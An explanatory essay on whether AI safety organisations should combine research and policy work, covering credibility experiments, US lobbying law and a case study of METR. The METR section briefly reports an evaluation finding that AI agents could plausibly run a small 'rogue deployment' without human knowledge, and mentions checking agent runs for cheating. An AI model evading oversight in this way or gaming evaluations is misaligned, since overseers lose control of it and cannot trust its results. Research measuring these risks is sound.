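# Combining technical research and policy work within AI safety organisations

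## What combining research and policy work means, and the arguments for and against it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its technical researchers run experiments on AI models, measure what the models can do and look for ways to keep them under human control. The field also includes policy work, because a safety method protects people only once the companies that build AI adopt it, and governments can require them to. Several organisations do both. For example, the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, has a separate lobbying arm, and the UK AI Security Institute runs its experiments inside a government department.

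People in the field disagree about whether AI safety organisations should combine technical research and policy work. They argue mostly about whether policymakers believe an organisation more or less when it also advises or campaigns, and whether its political aims bias its research. Money, staffing and legal form also matter, because they affect who can put pressure on whom.

### Research, policy work and hybrid organisations

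*Technical safety research* means experiments, measurements or theory about how AI systems behave and how to make them safe. In a well-known example, the nonprofit METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take people. Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce cites METR's finding that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 in *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026). Much technical safety research consists of *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

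*Policy work* is everything an organisation does to influence public rules or decisions. It includes *policy research*, which studies the options. The essay *Radical Optionality* (2026), for instance, considers leaving very powerful AI to the market or regulating it by the precautionary principle, then argues for a third approach. *Advice* goes to officials, often in private. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recalls meetings at the UK institute where specialists in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how the government should deal with AI. *Public advocacy* tries to change public opinion. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately and asking the US government to help develop them. *Lobbying* is narrower, and means asking lawmakers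 to support or oppose specific legislation, or asking the public to urge them to. One example is the campaign for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models.

A *hybrid organisation* does technical safety research and policy work under one leadership. A charity and a sister lobbying body run by the same people count as one hybrid, even if they are legally separate. A laboratory does not become a hybrid just because regulators use its results. Transluce is a borderline case. It is a nonprofit research lab, but its *Governance* page records that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The forum issued a standard for independent evaluations in December 2025 and an open letter in September 2026 urging companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

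By this definition, the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, are also hybrids, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers and policy staff. They are a different case because they sell the products that the rules would govern. A testing requirement raises their costs, or perhaps raises a smaller rival's costs by more. Steinhardt adds that safety work inside a company remains subject to its leaders' priorities, which commercial pressure ultimately dictates. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article about Anthropic's chief executive, accuses the company of having watered down bills. Anthropic may have thought those bills were bad, but when a company's honest judgement and its commercial interest favour the same position, an outsider cannot easily tell which one it is acting on. *Independence*, meaning freedom from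 control or reward by those whom the findings affect, has to be apparent to a reasonable outsider as well as real.

### The case for doing both

Researchers usually understand their own results better than anyone who speaks for them. An evaluation's result depends on which version of the model the testers had, how hard they tried to draw out a given ability, and what they counted as success. A lobbyist working from a summary will miss some of these details, which matter when somebody is writing a rule. Steinhardt's example is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of frontier models to run evaluations with standardised, state-of-the-art tools. He argues that without test suites that others can reproduce, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. Someone who builds tests for a living would immediately notice this gap, which the lawyer drafting the clause might miss.

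Officials also need to bring questions to researchers. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, describe how this worked in south-west Nebraska, where farms draw on a shrinking aquifer. Farmers and water managers told scientists which options they wanted to test, such as capping pumping or switching from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists then built models of how these options would affect the water level and put the models through peer review. Several water districts in Texas had no close ties to researchers. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but had no model to help them convince their constituents. The two regions surely differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most. Still, an AI research group that never meets an official could spend a year perfecting a measure that no regulator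 could use.

A research record also helps an organisation get officials' attention. Few officials can check a technical claim about AI for themselves, and Cash and colleagues found that people in this position judge by how the work was done, which experts took part and whether the organisation has been right before. A group that does only policy work has to rely on someone else's research record. Even Anton Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the fullest published attack on the combined model in AI safety, grants that the model served the field well while hardly anyone in politics knew about AI.

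Supporters also think too few people can do both. A senior researcher, writing on the UK AISI's website, called technical work close to policy "even more understaffed" than the rest of AI safety. The researcher chose their own job for this reason, but added that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher did the same.

### The case against

Leicht's main objection is that combining the two makes research findings look partisan. He says many safety organisations do "semi-scientific research", publicise it and then take it to policymakers, and he thinks each activity makes the others harder. A scientist who reports what experts agree on needs to seem neutral. If the scientist's organisation is also campaigning for a contested bill, opponents can dismiss the scientist as another campaigner, which Leicht says they have become practised at doing. Advocacy can also suffer, because advocates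 sometimes do best by being blunt or openly partisan, and an organisation with a research reputation to protect will hold them back. He also argues that safety groups look so alike to outsiders that one group's defeat hurts them all, as happened after SB 1047.

He bases all of this on his reading of American politics and offers no measurements. Experiments in other fields test the link between advocacy and trust more directly. He also says that research and advocacy do mix well when a subject has not yet become political, when politicians agree on a goal and want technical help in reaching it (he cites the great years of RAND, the American research institute), or when a party or movement wants its own supplier of ideas. Writing about the politics of 2025, he judged that AI safety organisations met none of these conditions. But such conditions can change within a few years, and an organisation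 cannot rebuild itself every time they do.

A second worry is that organisations may soften their criticism to keep their access to governments and companies. An adviser wants the minister to consult them again. An evaluator needs a company's permission to test its unreleased models, and may not be invited back after a harsh report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside inspection of AI companies, treats independence as the source of an auditor's credibility. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and company, and limits on selling the company other services. It also acknowledges that the pool of experts is small and that many of them hold shares in frontier companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators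 be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

Those remedies deal mostly with money and companies, but a hybrid organisation's conflict is often political, since its staff may sincerely want a particular law. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

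The last objection is that research and policy work are hard to manage together. Researchers want months to rerun an experiment, but a legislative deadline may leave four days. The two professions also hire differently, reward different things and use the same words in different senses. Steinhardt warns technically skilled people that going into politics means giving up their main advantage to compete with experienced political operators. He proposes that they instead influence the law by building measuring tools that make rules possible. He points out that nobody could hold oil and gas companies to account for methane leaks until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and that the EU then wrote satellite-verified standards for fuel imports.

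The work of people who stay close to policy also tends to broaden. When Irving started at the UK institute, roughly 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, 80% of it was on broad questions across most of the research teams. He seems to have enjoyed the change, but an organisation with only one such person would have to decide whether it needed specialist or broad advice.

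### Credibility, boundary organisations and honest brokers

Environmental science faced these problems decades before AI safety did, and scholars who studied it developed a useful vocabulary. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and colleagues argue that information influences decisions only if its intended users find it sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate. *Credibility* is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. *Salience* is relevance to a choice users face at the time. *Legitimacy* is the fairness of the process that produced the information, including whether it took account of users' values and concerns.

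Information must reach a threshold on each quality, and falling short on one can make it ineffective even if it is strong on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, failed on salience because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it answered. Improving one quality can also weaken another. If researchers meet officials often, their work becomes more salient, but it may become less credible because it appears politically influenced. Sometimes such contact improves both, as when local people supply data that improve a model. The dispute about hybrids involves the same trade-off, and Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing the qualities.

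Their evidence comes from case studies in water, climate forecasting, farming and fisheries, together with workshops and a review of earlier work. It cannot show how much each quality matters. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) complain that the concepts are hazy and that hardly anyone uses them to evaluate organisations systematically. For example, a legislator might think an AI safety evaluation competent but discount it because the evaluators want a ban. That could be called a failure of credibility or of legitimacy. The chapters that follow use *credibility* to cover both, meaning how far policymakers believe what an organisation says, whether or not it is right.

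*Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) starts from the finding that no fixed, essential difference separates science from politics. Scientists and officials draw the line between them case by case. Blurring that line can produce better policy, but it can also politicise science or present political choices as technical ones. A *boundary organisation* is an institution meant to keep the blurring within limits. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for such an organisation. It helps the two sides make things that both can use, such as an agreed model or standard; it involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate; and it answers separately to each side.

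The last criterion, accountability to both politics and science, matters most. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research on air pollution, so the institute would be in trouble if either came to think its science was slanted. Many hybrids in AI safety would fail this test, since combining research with policy work does not by itself make an organisation answerable to anyone in politics or in science. A charity with one large donor, for example, answers chiefly to that donor. Guston and colleagues presented the value of boundary organisations as a hypothesis, and one of their own examples shows a limit. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, mainly to save money, despite the office's reputation for neutrality.

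In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr (2007) distinguishes four idealised roles for individual experts. The *pure scientist* stays out of policy altogether. The *science arbiter* answers a decision maker's factual questions. The *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, while the *honest broker* lays out the range of options or widens it. Suppose an evaluation shows that a new model can help a novice attack a power grid. An arbiter would tell a legislative committee how reliable the result was. An advocate would urge the committee to require a licence for such models. A broker would describe licensing, compulsory testing, better defences for the grid and doing nothing, with the likely consequences of each.

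Pielke considers advocacy a noble role in a democracy. He objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who claims to be reporting the science while using it to push one policy. In a later summary of the framework, he also says that committees do arbitration and honest brokering best, because any one person has biases and sees only part of a problem. A hybrid organisation can assign different roles to different staff, but they all work under one name, so a legislator who has heard from its lobbyist may not later accept its scientist as an arbiter.

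### How policy goals can shape research

One objection is that policy work skews the research agenda. This *agenda shaping* can affect which questions researchers choose, how they design studies or how they report results. These effects differ in how bad they are and how they could be detected.

Policy goals can influence which questions an organisation studies. One that wants a law on AI-assisted cyberattacks may well decide to study cyberattacks. Checking for this influence would mean comparing the organisation's projects with its policy priorities year by year, and looking at the terms of its grants and the proposals it turned down. Such influence need not be a fault. The Nebraska farmers chose the question about capping pumping without choosing the answer. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), a guide to research on the safety of online platforms, makes a similar distinction among nonprofit researchers.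 It says that they often do original research that advances advocacy and policy development, and that some of their work is "more advocacy-motivated". But a group that looks only for dangers could publish ten sound papers that together give readers a lopsided picture, which is why the rejected proposals are worth seeing.

Bias in a study's design is hard to detect. An evaluator who hopes for an alarming result can give the model leading instructions, allow it many attempts and set a low bar for "dangerous". One who hopes for reassurance can do the reverse. Either might do so without noticing, and the finished paper could still look respectable. The best check would be for people with different politics to repeat the study, vary the doubtful choices and see whether the result holds. It also helps if the researchers register a plan before the experiment, particularly if they specify what result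 would count against the policy they favour.

Disclosures can show where an interest might have influenced research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field of AI security, includes an unusually frank disclosure that several of its recommendations match the services of Irregular, a company some of its authors work with, and could enlarge Irregular's market. It adds that Irregular's researchers helped design the interview protocol and the workshops behind the agenda. This interest is commercial, but a political interest could influence research at the same stage. The disclosure proves that there was an opportunity to influence the design, but not that another protocol would have produced different priorities.

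Reporting comes after the results are in, when someone decides what to include in the abstract, the press release and the legislator's briefing, and what to leave unpublished. An investigator can compare the briefing with the full results to see whether the caveats were kept. Experiments that the organisation started but never published, and release dates that repeatedly fall just before a vote, may also suggest that policy aims influenced the reporting. Hybrid organisations' reporting is easier to check than most, because the same organisation writes both the paper and the briefing.

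### What US tax law allows

Many organisations in the field are American, and the US tax code considerably affects how they are structured. A *501(c)(3)* organisation is a charity. It pays no income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may lobby only a little and may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. A *501(c)(4)*, or social welfare organisation, is also tax-exempt, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, it may make lobbying for its cause its only activity. It may also campaign in elections, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*).

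Much policy work does not legally count as lobbying. The IRS defines lobbying as attempts to influence legislation, which does not include the decisions of executive agencies or courts. Chung lists further exceptions for nonpartisan research, discussion of broad issues without reference to specific bills, and testimony that a legislature has officially requested. So a charity can publish a comparison of liability rules, teach a regulator how to read an evaluation and testify at a committee's official request without using any of its lobbying allowance. However, under the IRS definition, talking to an executive official who helps to shape a bill is direct lobbying if the main purpose is to influence the bill. Appeals to the public count too, as "grass roots" lobbying, and Chung cites a court decision that applied the label to articles that named no bill.

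By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, but no fixed figure defines "substantial". A charity other than a church or a private foundation can choose a spending test instead, under section 501(h), by filing a short form. Chung quotes a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* page gives the rates, which apply to the charity's total yearly spending on its exempt purposes. For a charity that spends $5 million, the calculation is as follows:

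| Part of yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3,500,000 | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total: $5,000,000 | | $400,000 |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its allowance, $100,000 in this case, on grass-roots lobbying. If it overspends in one year, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, so this one would owe $25,000 if it spent $500,000 on lobbying. A charity loses its tax exemption if it normally spends more than 150% of either limit, which the IRS generally judges over four years.

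The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. The $5 million charity may therefore spend 8% of its budget on lobbying, but one that spends $50 million may use only 2%. This gives large organisations that want to lobby seriously a reason to set up a 501(c)(4) beside the charity. The Supreme Court pointed to that arrangement in 1983, when it upheld the limit on lobbying by charities in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The Court reasoned that Congress had declined to subsidise lobbying but had not silenced anyone, since a group could lobby through one body while a separate charity collected deductible gifts for its other work.

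Pairing a 501(c)(3) charity with a 501(c)(4) lobbying arm keeps their money separate. The two can share leaders, though, so the lobbying arm's goals may still influence the charity's research. A charity that expects to lobby heavily has reason to set up the separate arm early, because if it loses its status through too much lobbying, it cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

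## Experiments on whether advocacy costs researchers their credibility

Experimenters can test Leicht's claim that campaigning makes research look partisan, because it is about how readers react. They usually give two groups the same text, change only the author's name or what readers learn about the author's politics, and compare how credible each group finds it. Social scientists have done this with civil servants, elected politicians and the public, mostly on economic policy and climate change.

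### How officials judge the source of a report

The closest test of credibility with policymakers is *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), a study of 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments. The analysts read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples cut their tax by shifting income to the lower earner. The research came from academics, think tanks and advocacy groups that do research, such as the Canadian Labour Congress. The analysts rated each piece on a four-point scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". For many of the analysts, Doberstein had randomly switched the authors' names without changing the text.

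The name on a paper greatly affected how credible readers found it. Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein's own account of the first round in British Columbia, gives two examples. A minimum-wage paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of any on that subject under its true label. When he credited it to University of Toronto academics, the odds that a reader would choose a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300%. A paper actually by Toronto economists rated very well, but the odds fell by 68% when readers thought it came from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank. If half of all readers would have called a paper at least "somewhat credible", the first change in odds would raise that share to almost 80% and the second would cut it to about 24%.

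Academics ranked highest overall, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. Doberstein (2017), in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research*, found the same pattern when he repeated the experiment in three more provinces. He also concluded that analysts give much less credence to sources they see as ideological.

This ranking looks bad for hybrids, but it cannot show how much a think tank would gain by giving up advocacy. Universities have prestige and peer review as well as a reputation for staying out of campaigns, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages. It also measured opinions of a short excerpt, and an analyst who has a low opinion of a think tank may still put its figures in a briefing. The analysts may have been wrong, too. In *Do think-tanks matter?* (UBC Okanagan News, 2016), Doberstein said that many were "in essence giving academics a free pass".

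Officials also respond to a messenger's nationality, an even weaker cue than an institution's name. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes a trial in which more than 2,000 Peruvian officials received messages about a website summarising over 400 studies. They showed far more interest when the messenger was an American student than when it was a Peruvian one, although the evidence was the same.

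Sources that lack credibility may still have influence, however. Cruz (2026), in *Unreliable yet influential?*, asked whether sources find it harder to persuade politicians who distrust them. About 300 elected officials in Chile, from local councillors to members of Congress, first estimated how a politician like themselves would rate various sources from 1 to 7. The average was 5.5 for an academic and a government agency combined, and 4.3 for four interest groups. The gap was smaller, but still present, when politicians shared a group's politics. Left-wing politicians gave a bank workers' union 4.9, and right-wing politicians gave it 3.9. An invented housing association scored 5.0, almost as high as the government agency, probably because the politicians knew nothing against it.

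The same politicians then read three policy proposals, and Cruz varied who raised the objections to each. If credibility drives persuasion, objections from a more trusted source should have lowered support more. Support for a housing proposal was 5.5 out of 10 when the critic was an academic and 5.4 when it was the invented association. Support for a nuclear energy proposal was 3.8 when the critic was the government agency and 4.3 when it was Oceana, an environmental group. The nuclear energy difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, and a sample of 300 could easily miss a modest effect. Cruz adds that the labels identifying the critics may have been too brief for the politicians to notice. Only about 13% of the politicians contacted responded, so those who did may be unusual.

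### How the public judges scientists who advocate

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries a majority think scientists should engage more in policymaking. But people who support this in general may still think less of a scientist who backs a particular law.

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on this question, using a fictional climate scientist called Dr Dave Wilson. According to a co-author's account in The Conversation, more than 1,200 American adults each read his biography and one of six versions of a Facebook post promoting an interview with him. In some versions, Wilson described recent evidence or weighed up several policies. In others, he called for action without saying what kind, or backed either limits on emissions from coal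 plants or the building of more nuclear plants. His credibility fell only when he backed nuclear power, and Eos reports that the drop was slight. Trust in scientists in general did not noticeably decline.

The coal version did not lower Wilson's credibility, so the choice of policy seems to have mattered more than the advocacy itself. But the advocacy was mild, since participants never saw the interview and rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated. Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say whatever they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

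Several of the same researchers then varied how contested the policy was. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Every version stated the dangers, and some also proposed either a policy that few people would oppose or a divisive one. For flu, the first was a law requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the second was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot.

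*Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) later fixed errors in the data, which changed some figures but none of the main findings. Backing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. The divisive proposals on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference, and the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points. Mild proposals on climate change and severe weather each raised it by about 0.3 points. In a pilot survey, people had rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four divisive proposals and the severe weather law the least. This fits the results, but four topics are too few to establish a trend.

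The participants also guessed at Wilson's motives. Those who thought he wanted to persuade people did not find him less credible, and on two topics they found him more so. Those who thought he wanted to serve the public found him much more credible. The flu-shot proposal lowered ratings of that motive by 0.37 points, and each point was associated with 0.34 points of credibility. Multiplying the two gives 0.13 points, or about a third of the credibility he lost by making the proposal. The experimenters did not manipulate motives directly, so some participants may have disliked the proposal, rated Wilson less credible for it, and thought worse of his motives as a result.

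In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had 491 Americans read profiles of two invented environmental researchers. One belonged to activist groups, attended rallies, wrote to politicians and saw no strong divide between research and activism, which makes this profile the closest in these experiments to a hybrid organisation. The other gave interviews and wrote for the public as a "neutral expert". Readers rated the activist slightly less competent, at 5.44 out of 7 against 5.65, and slightly more hypocritical. They agreed with the two about equally and found them equally moral. The differences were small, and may partly come from readers favouring the word "neutral" rather than penalising activism.

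The second experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, with 636 people, compared an activist scientist, who organised street protests and had recently been arrested at a railway blockade, with a scientist who only taught and did research. Confidence in the activist's findings averaged 6.71 out of 10, against 8.15 for the other scientist, and trust in the activist's whole field was also slightly lower. Left-leaning participants and those with high trust in science reacted less strongly. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found that scientists who joined a protest were no less credible than those who only endorsed it. Thürmer and colleagues point out that it did not compare either group with scientists who stayed out of the matter.

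The largest losses of trust were in an experiment on party politics. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the following summer, in which half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary around the average, and social scientists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.) Biden supporters' trust that the journal was well informed rose by 0.11, and their trust that it was unbiased did not change significantly. The endorsement did not noticeably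 change participants' opinions of the candidates.

Zhang also measured behaviour by letting participants choose where to read about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for articles from *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so people had reason to want this information.

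### Why the results differ

The experiments tested very different acts. Measured in standard deviations, the main effects were as follows:

| What the scientist or journal did | Effect on credibility | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Backed a mild law on climate change | +0.21 | Beall and colleagues |
| Backed compulsory flu shots | −0.27 | Beall and colleagues |
| Joined rallies and wrote to politicians | −0.15 | Thürmer and colleagues |
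| Organised protests and got arrested | −0.63 | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Endorsed Biden, as judged by Trump supporters | −0.85 | Zhang |

The experimenters asked somewhat different questions, some about competence and others about overall credibility, so small differences between the rows mean little. The broad pattern is still clear. Almost everyone can agree with a scientist who wants something done about a danger, but one who backs a contested measure reveals values that some readers reject, and a journal that endorses a candidate shows half the country that it is on the other side. Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's result similarly, using Donner's scale of advocacy, where telling people how to vote is near the top, well above recommending a policy.

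Reporting only the average reaction to a scientist's advocacy could also hide a sharp fall in trust among opponents. If Zhang had pooled Trump and Biden supporters, the endorsement would have appeared to lower trust in *Nature* by about 0.27 standard deviations, the same as Wilson's loss from advocating compulsory flu shots. All of that drop came from Trump supporters, since Biden supporters' trust rose slightly.

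Advocacy also seems to reduce trust more when it surprises people. Before the experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. The second group may already have trusted the journal less. An experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, described by Beall and colleagues, suggests another explanation. A persuasive message from climate scientists raised trust among people who had been led to expect persuasion, but lowered it among people who expected only information. This fits Pielke's complaint about stealth advocates, since readers seem to mind advocacy more when it comes from someone they thought was a neutral expert.

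### From climate scientists to AI safety organisations

The penalty for advocacy could be larger or smaller among officials than among the public. Officials know more about what each group wants, so they can discount an advocate's conclusion and still use the data. But a civil servant has to defend a briefing to ministers of any party, and a source with known politics is awkward to defend even if the civil servant believes it. Doberstein's results suggest that analysts react strongly to a source's identity. Legislators have more freedom to use sympathetic sources, and the Chilean politicians trusted groups on their own side more. These reactions may be stronger in AI policy, because officials who cannot check a technical result have little besides its source to judge it by.

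Officials can also ask other researchers what they think of a scientist's work. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that only a scientist's peers can judge whether the work is objective. Advocacy might therefore damage a scientist's standing with colleagues even if the public does not mind. An AI safety organisation that lost the respect of other machine-learning researchers would probably lose officials' trust soon afterwards, and surveys of the public would not show why.

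Most of the experiments on the public concern one invented scientist, whereas a hybrid organisation has many people working under one name. The studies of *Nature* and of Canadian think tanks are better guides here because they concern how people judge institutions. Doberstein found that the name on a report strongly affects its credibility, and Zhang found that a journal's political endorsement made some people less willing to read its articles on vaccines. Neither tested whether a separate lobbying arm protects the research body. Zhang's results suggest that separation may not fully protect it, because the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, who had nothing to do with it. That trust fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, between a sixth and a quarter of the loss to *Nature* itself. A charity that shares its leaders and most of its name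 with a lobbying group should expect to suffer a larger share of the group's loss. The spillover also gives some support to Leicht's view that one safety group's politics can hurt the others, although the milder posts Kotcher tested produced no such effect.

Results from a single exposure are hardest to apply to long relationships. Zhang's participants learned one fact about a journal and answered questions minutes later, and nobody knows how long their distrust lasted. An official who has worked with a team of evaluators for two years has seen whether their warnings came true and whether they admitted their mistakes. Cash and colleagues found that people who cannot check a claim rely on this kind of record. A good record might make one campaign easy to forgive, but repeated campaigns could equally erode the goodwill. Cruz lists repeated lobbying among the things a one-off survey cannot capture.

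Party politics may also work differently for AI. Most of these studies took place in the United States, on subjects such as climate change and COVID that already divided the parties. Thürmer and colleagues expect weaker effects where a topic is less polarised. If an AI bill has support in both parties, an organisation that backs it may lose little credibility with either, but that could change quickly once party leaders take sides.

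### What the experiments predict for hybrid organisations

Civil servants are likely to give less credence to a hybrid's reports if they see it as a campaigning group, even when the reports are good. They might then ask a university or a government laboratory to repeat the hybrid's measurements. A new organisation will probably start with a fair amount of trust, as the invented housing association did, and lose some when it first takes a side that people did not expect. If it announces from the start that it will campaign, it should lose less trust at that point, though some officials will have been wary of it all along.

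General calls to make AI safer, or support for a rule that hardly anyone opposes, should do little harm to researchers' credibility and may even improve it. Campaigning for a contested bill should do more harm, mainly among the bill's opponents, and siding with a party or candidate should do the most. An organisation that needs votes from both parties therefore has to watch its reputation with the less friendly party, since a good average across both could hide the damage. A separate lobbying arm should help to the extent that officials think of it as separate from the organisation.

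An organisation may also influence politicians who don't trust it. Chilean politicians rated interest groups low on credibility but seemed to weigh their objections much like anyone else's. A legislature might adopt a hybrid organisation's proposal because the argument was good, because voters liked it or because a powerful ally supported it, so its adoption is weak evidence that lawmakers believed the organisation's research.

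## METR: measuring AI systems and being accepted as independent

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It says it aims to understand whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. METR mostly measures AI systems, and most of its policy work is technical advice, so its history shows how far an organisation can keep policymakers' trust by keeping to the evidence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR's staff work inside their offices, and critics began to ask publicly whether METR was independent enough to check the two companies.

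### Origins and policy work

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. According to METR's *Updates* page, the team announced its departure in September 2023 and took its present name that December. It was already doing policy work before the name change. In June 2023 it responded to a US government consultation on making AI developers accountable, and a week after announcing the split it published a case for *responsible scaling policies*.

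A responsible scaling policy is a set of rules that an AI company writes for itself, tying its safeguards to what its models can do. The company names a dangerous capability, such as doing AI research without human help, tests its models for it, and says in advance what protections it will need once a model has it. On its *Careers* page, METR says it helped propose this approach and that most major AI developers have adopted it. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with such policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

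These policies work only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and METR has spent much of its effort developing ways to do that. In a progress report for donors, METR (2025) announced new work to regularly assess whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The same worry seems to have led to both the policy idea and the research agenda. This is the mildest kind of agenda shaping, since it affects which questions METR asks.

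Not all of METR's findings have been alarming, and an organisation that wanted only to frighten legislators could have left out the less alarming ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As it told donors in a *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. But it also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

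Public bodies use METR mainly as a technical adviser. It has a contract to help the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that deals with the most general AI models, work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute, which donates to it. It belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST. It has commented on draft guidance from NIST, reporting rules proposed by the US Commerce Department and the White House's AI Action Plan. At least one government unit runs evaluations on Hawk, METR's free software. METR has policy staff, but others there also deal with officials. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September 2026, and The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names Ajeya Cotra, a member of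 METR's technical staff, as one of three speakers due to brief senators that month.

METR says it publishes research "so that the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions", and its stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI systems, their risks and how well safeguards work. No entry on its *Updates* page, which goes back to 2023, announces support for a bill or a candidate. But METR does make recommendations. It has argued that testing models only before release is an inadequate way to manage risk, set out what companies should disclose, and urged developers to treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. It seems to make recommendations freely about how people should measure and report risk, but to leave it to others to recommend what the law should forbid.

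In Pielke's terms, METR is a science arbiter that sometimes advocates procedures. The experiments on source credibility suggest that such mild advocacy reduces trust only slightly. But METR has an interest in these recommendations, because more outside testing would give organisations like it a larger role, even if unpaid. Its views on who should inspect AI companies therefore warrant a little more caution than its measurements.

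### The time horizon

METR is best known for measuring the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task that a system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 of them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

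ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance is 50%. Success 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1. If *b* were 1, each doubling of a task's length would halve the odds, so the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then reach 80% reliability only on two-hour tasks.

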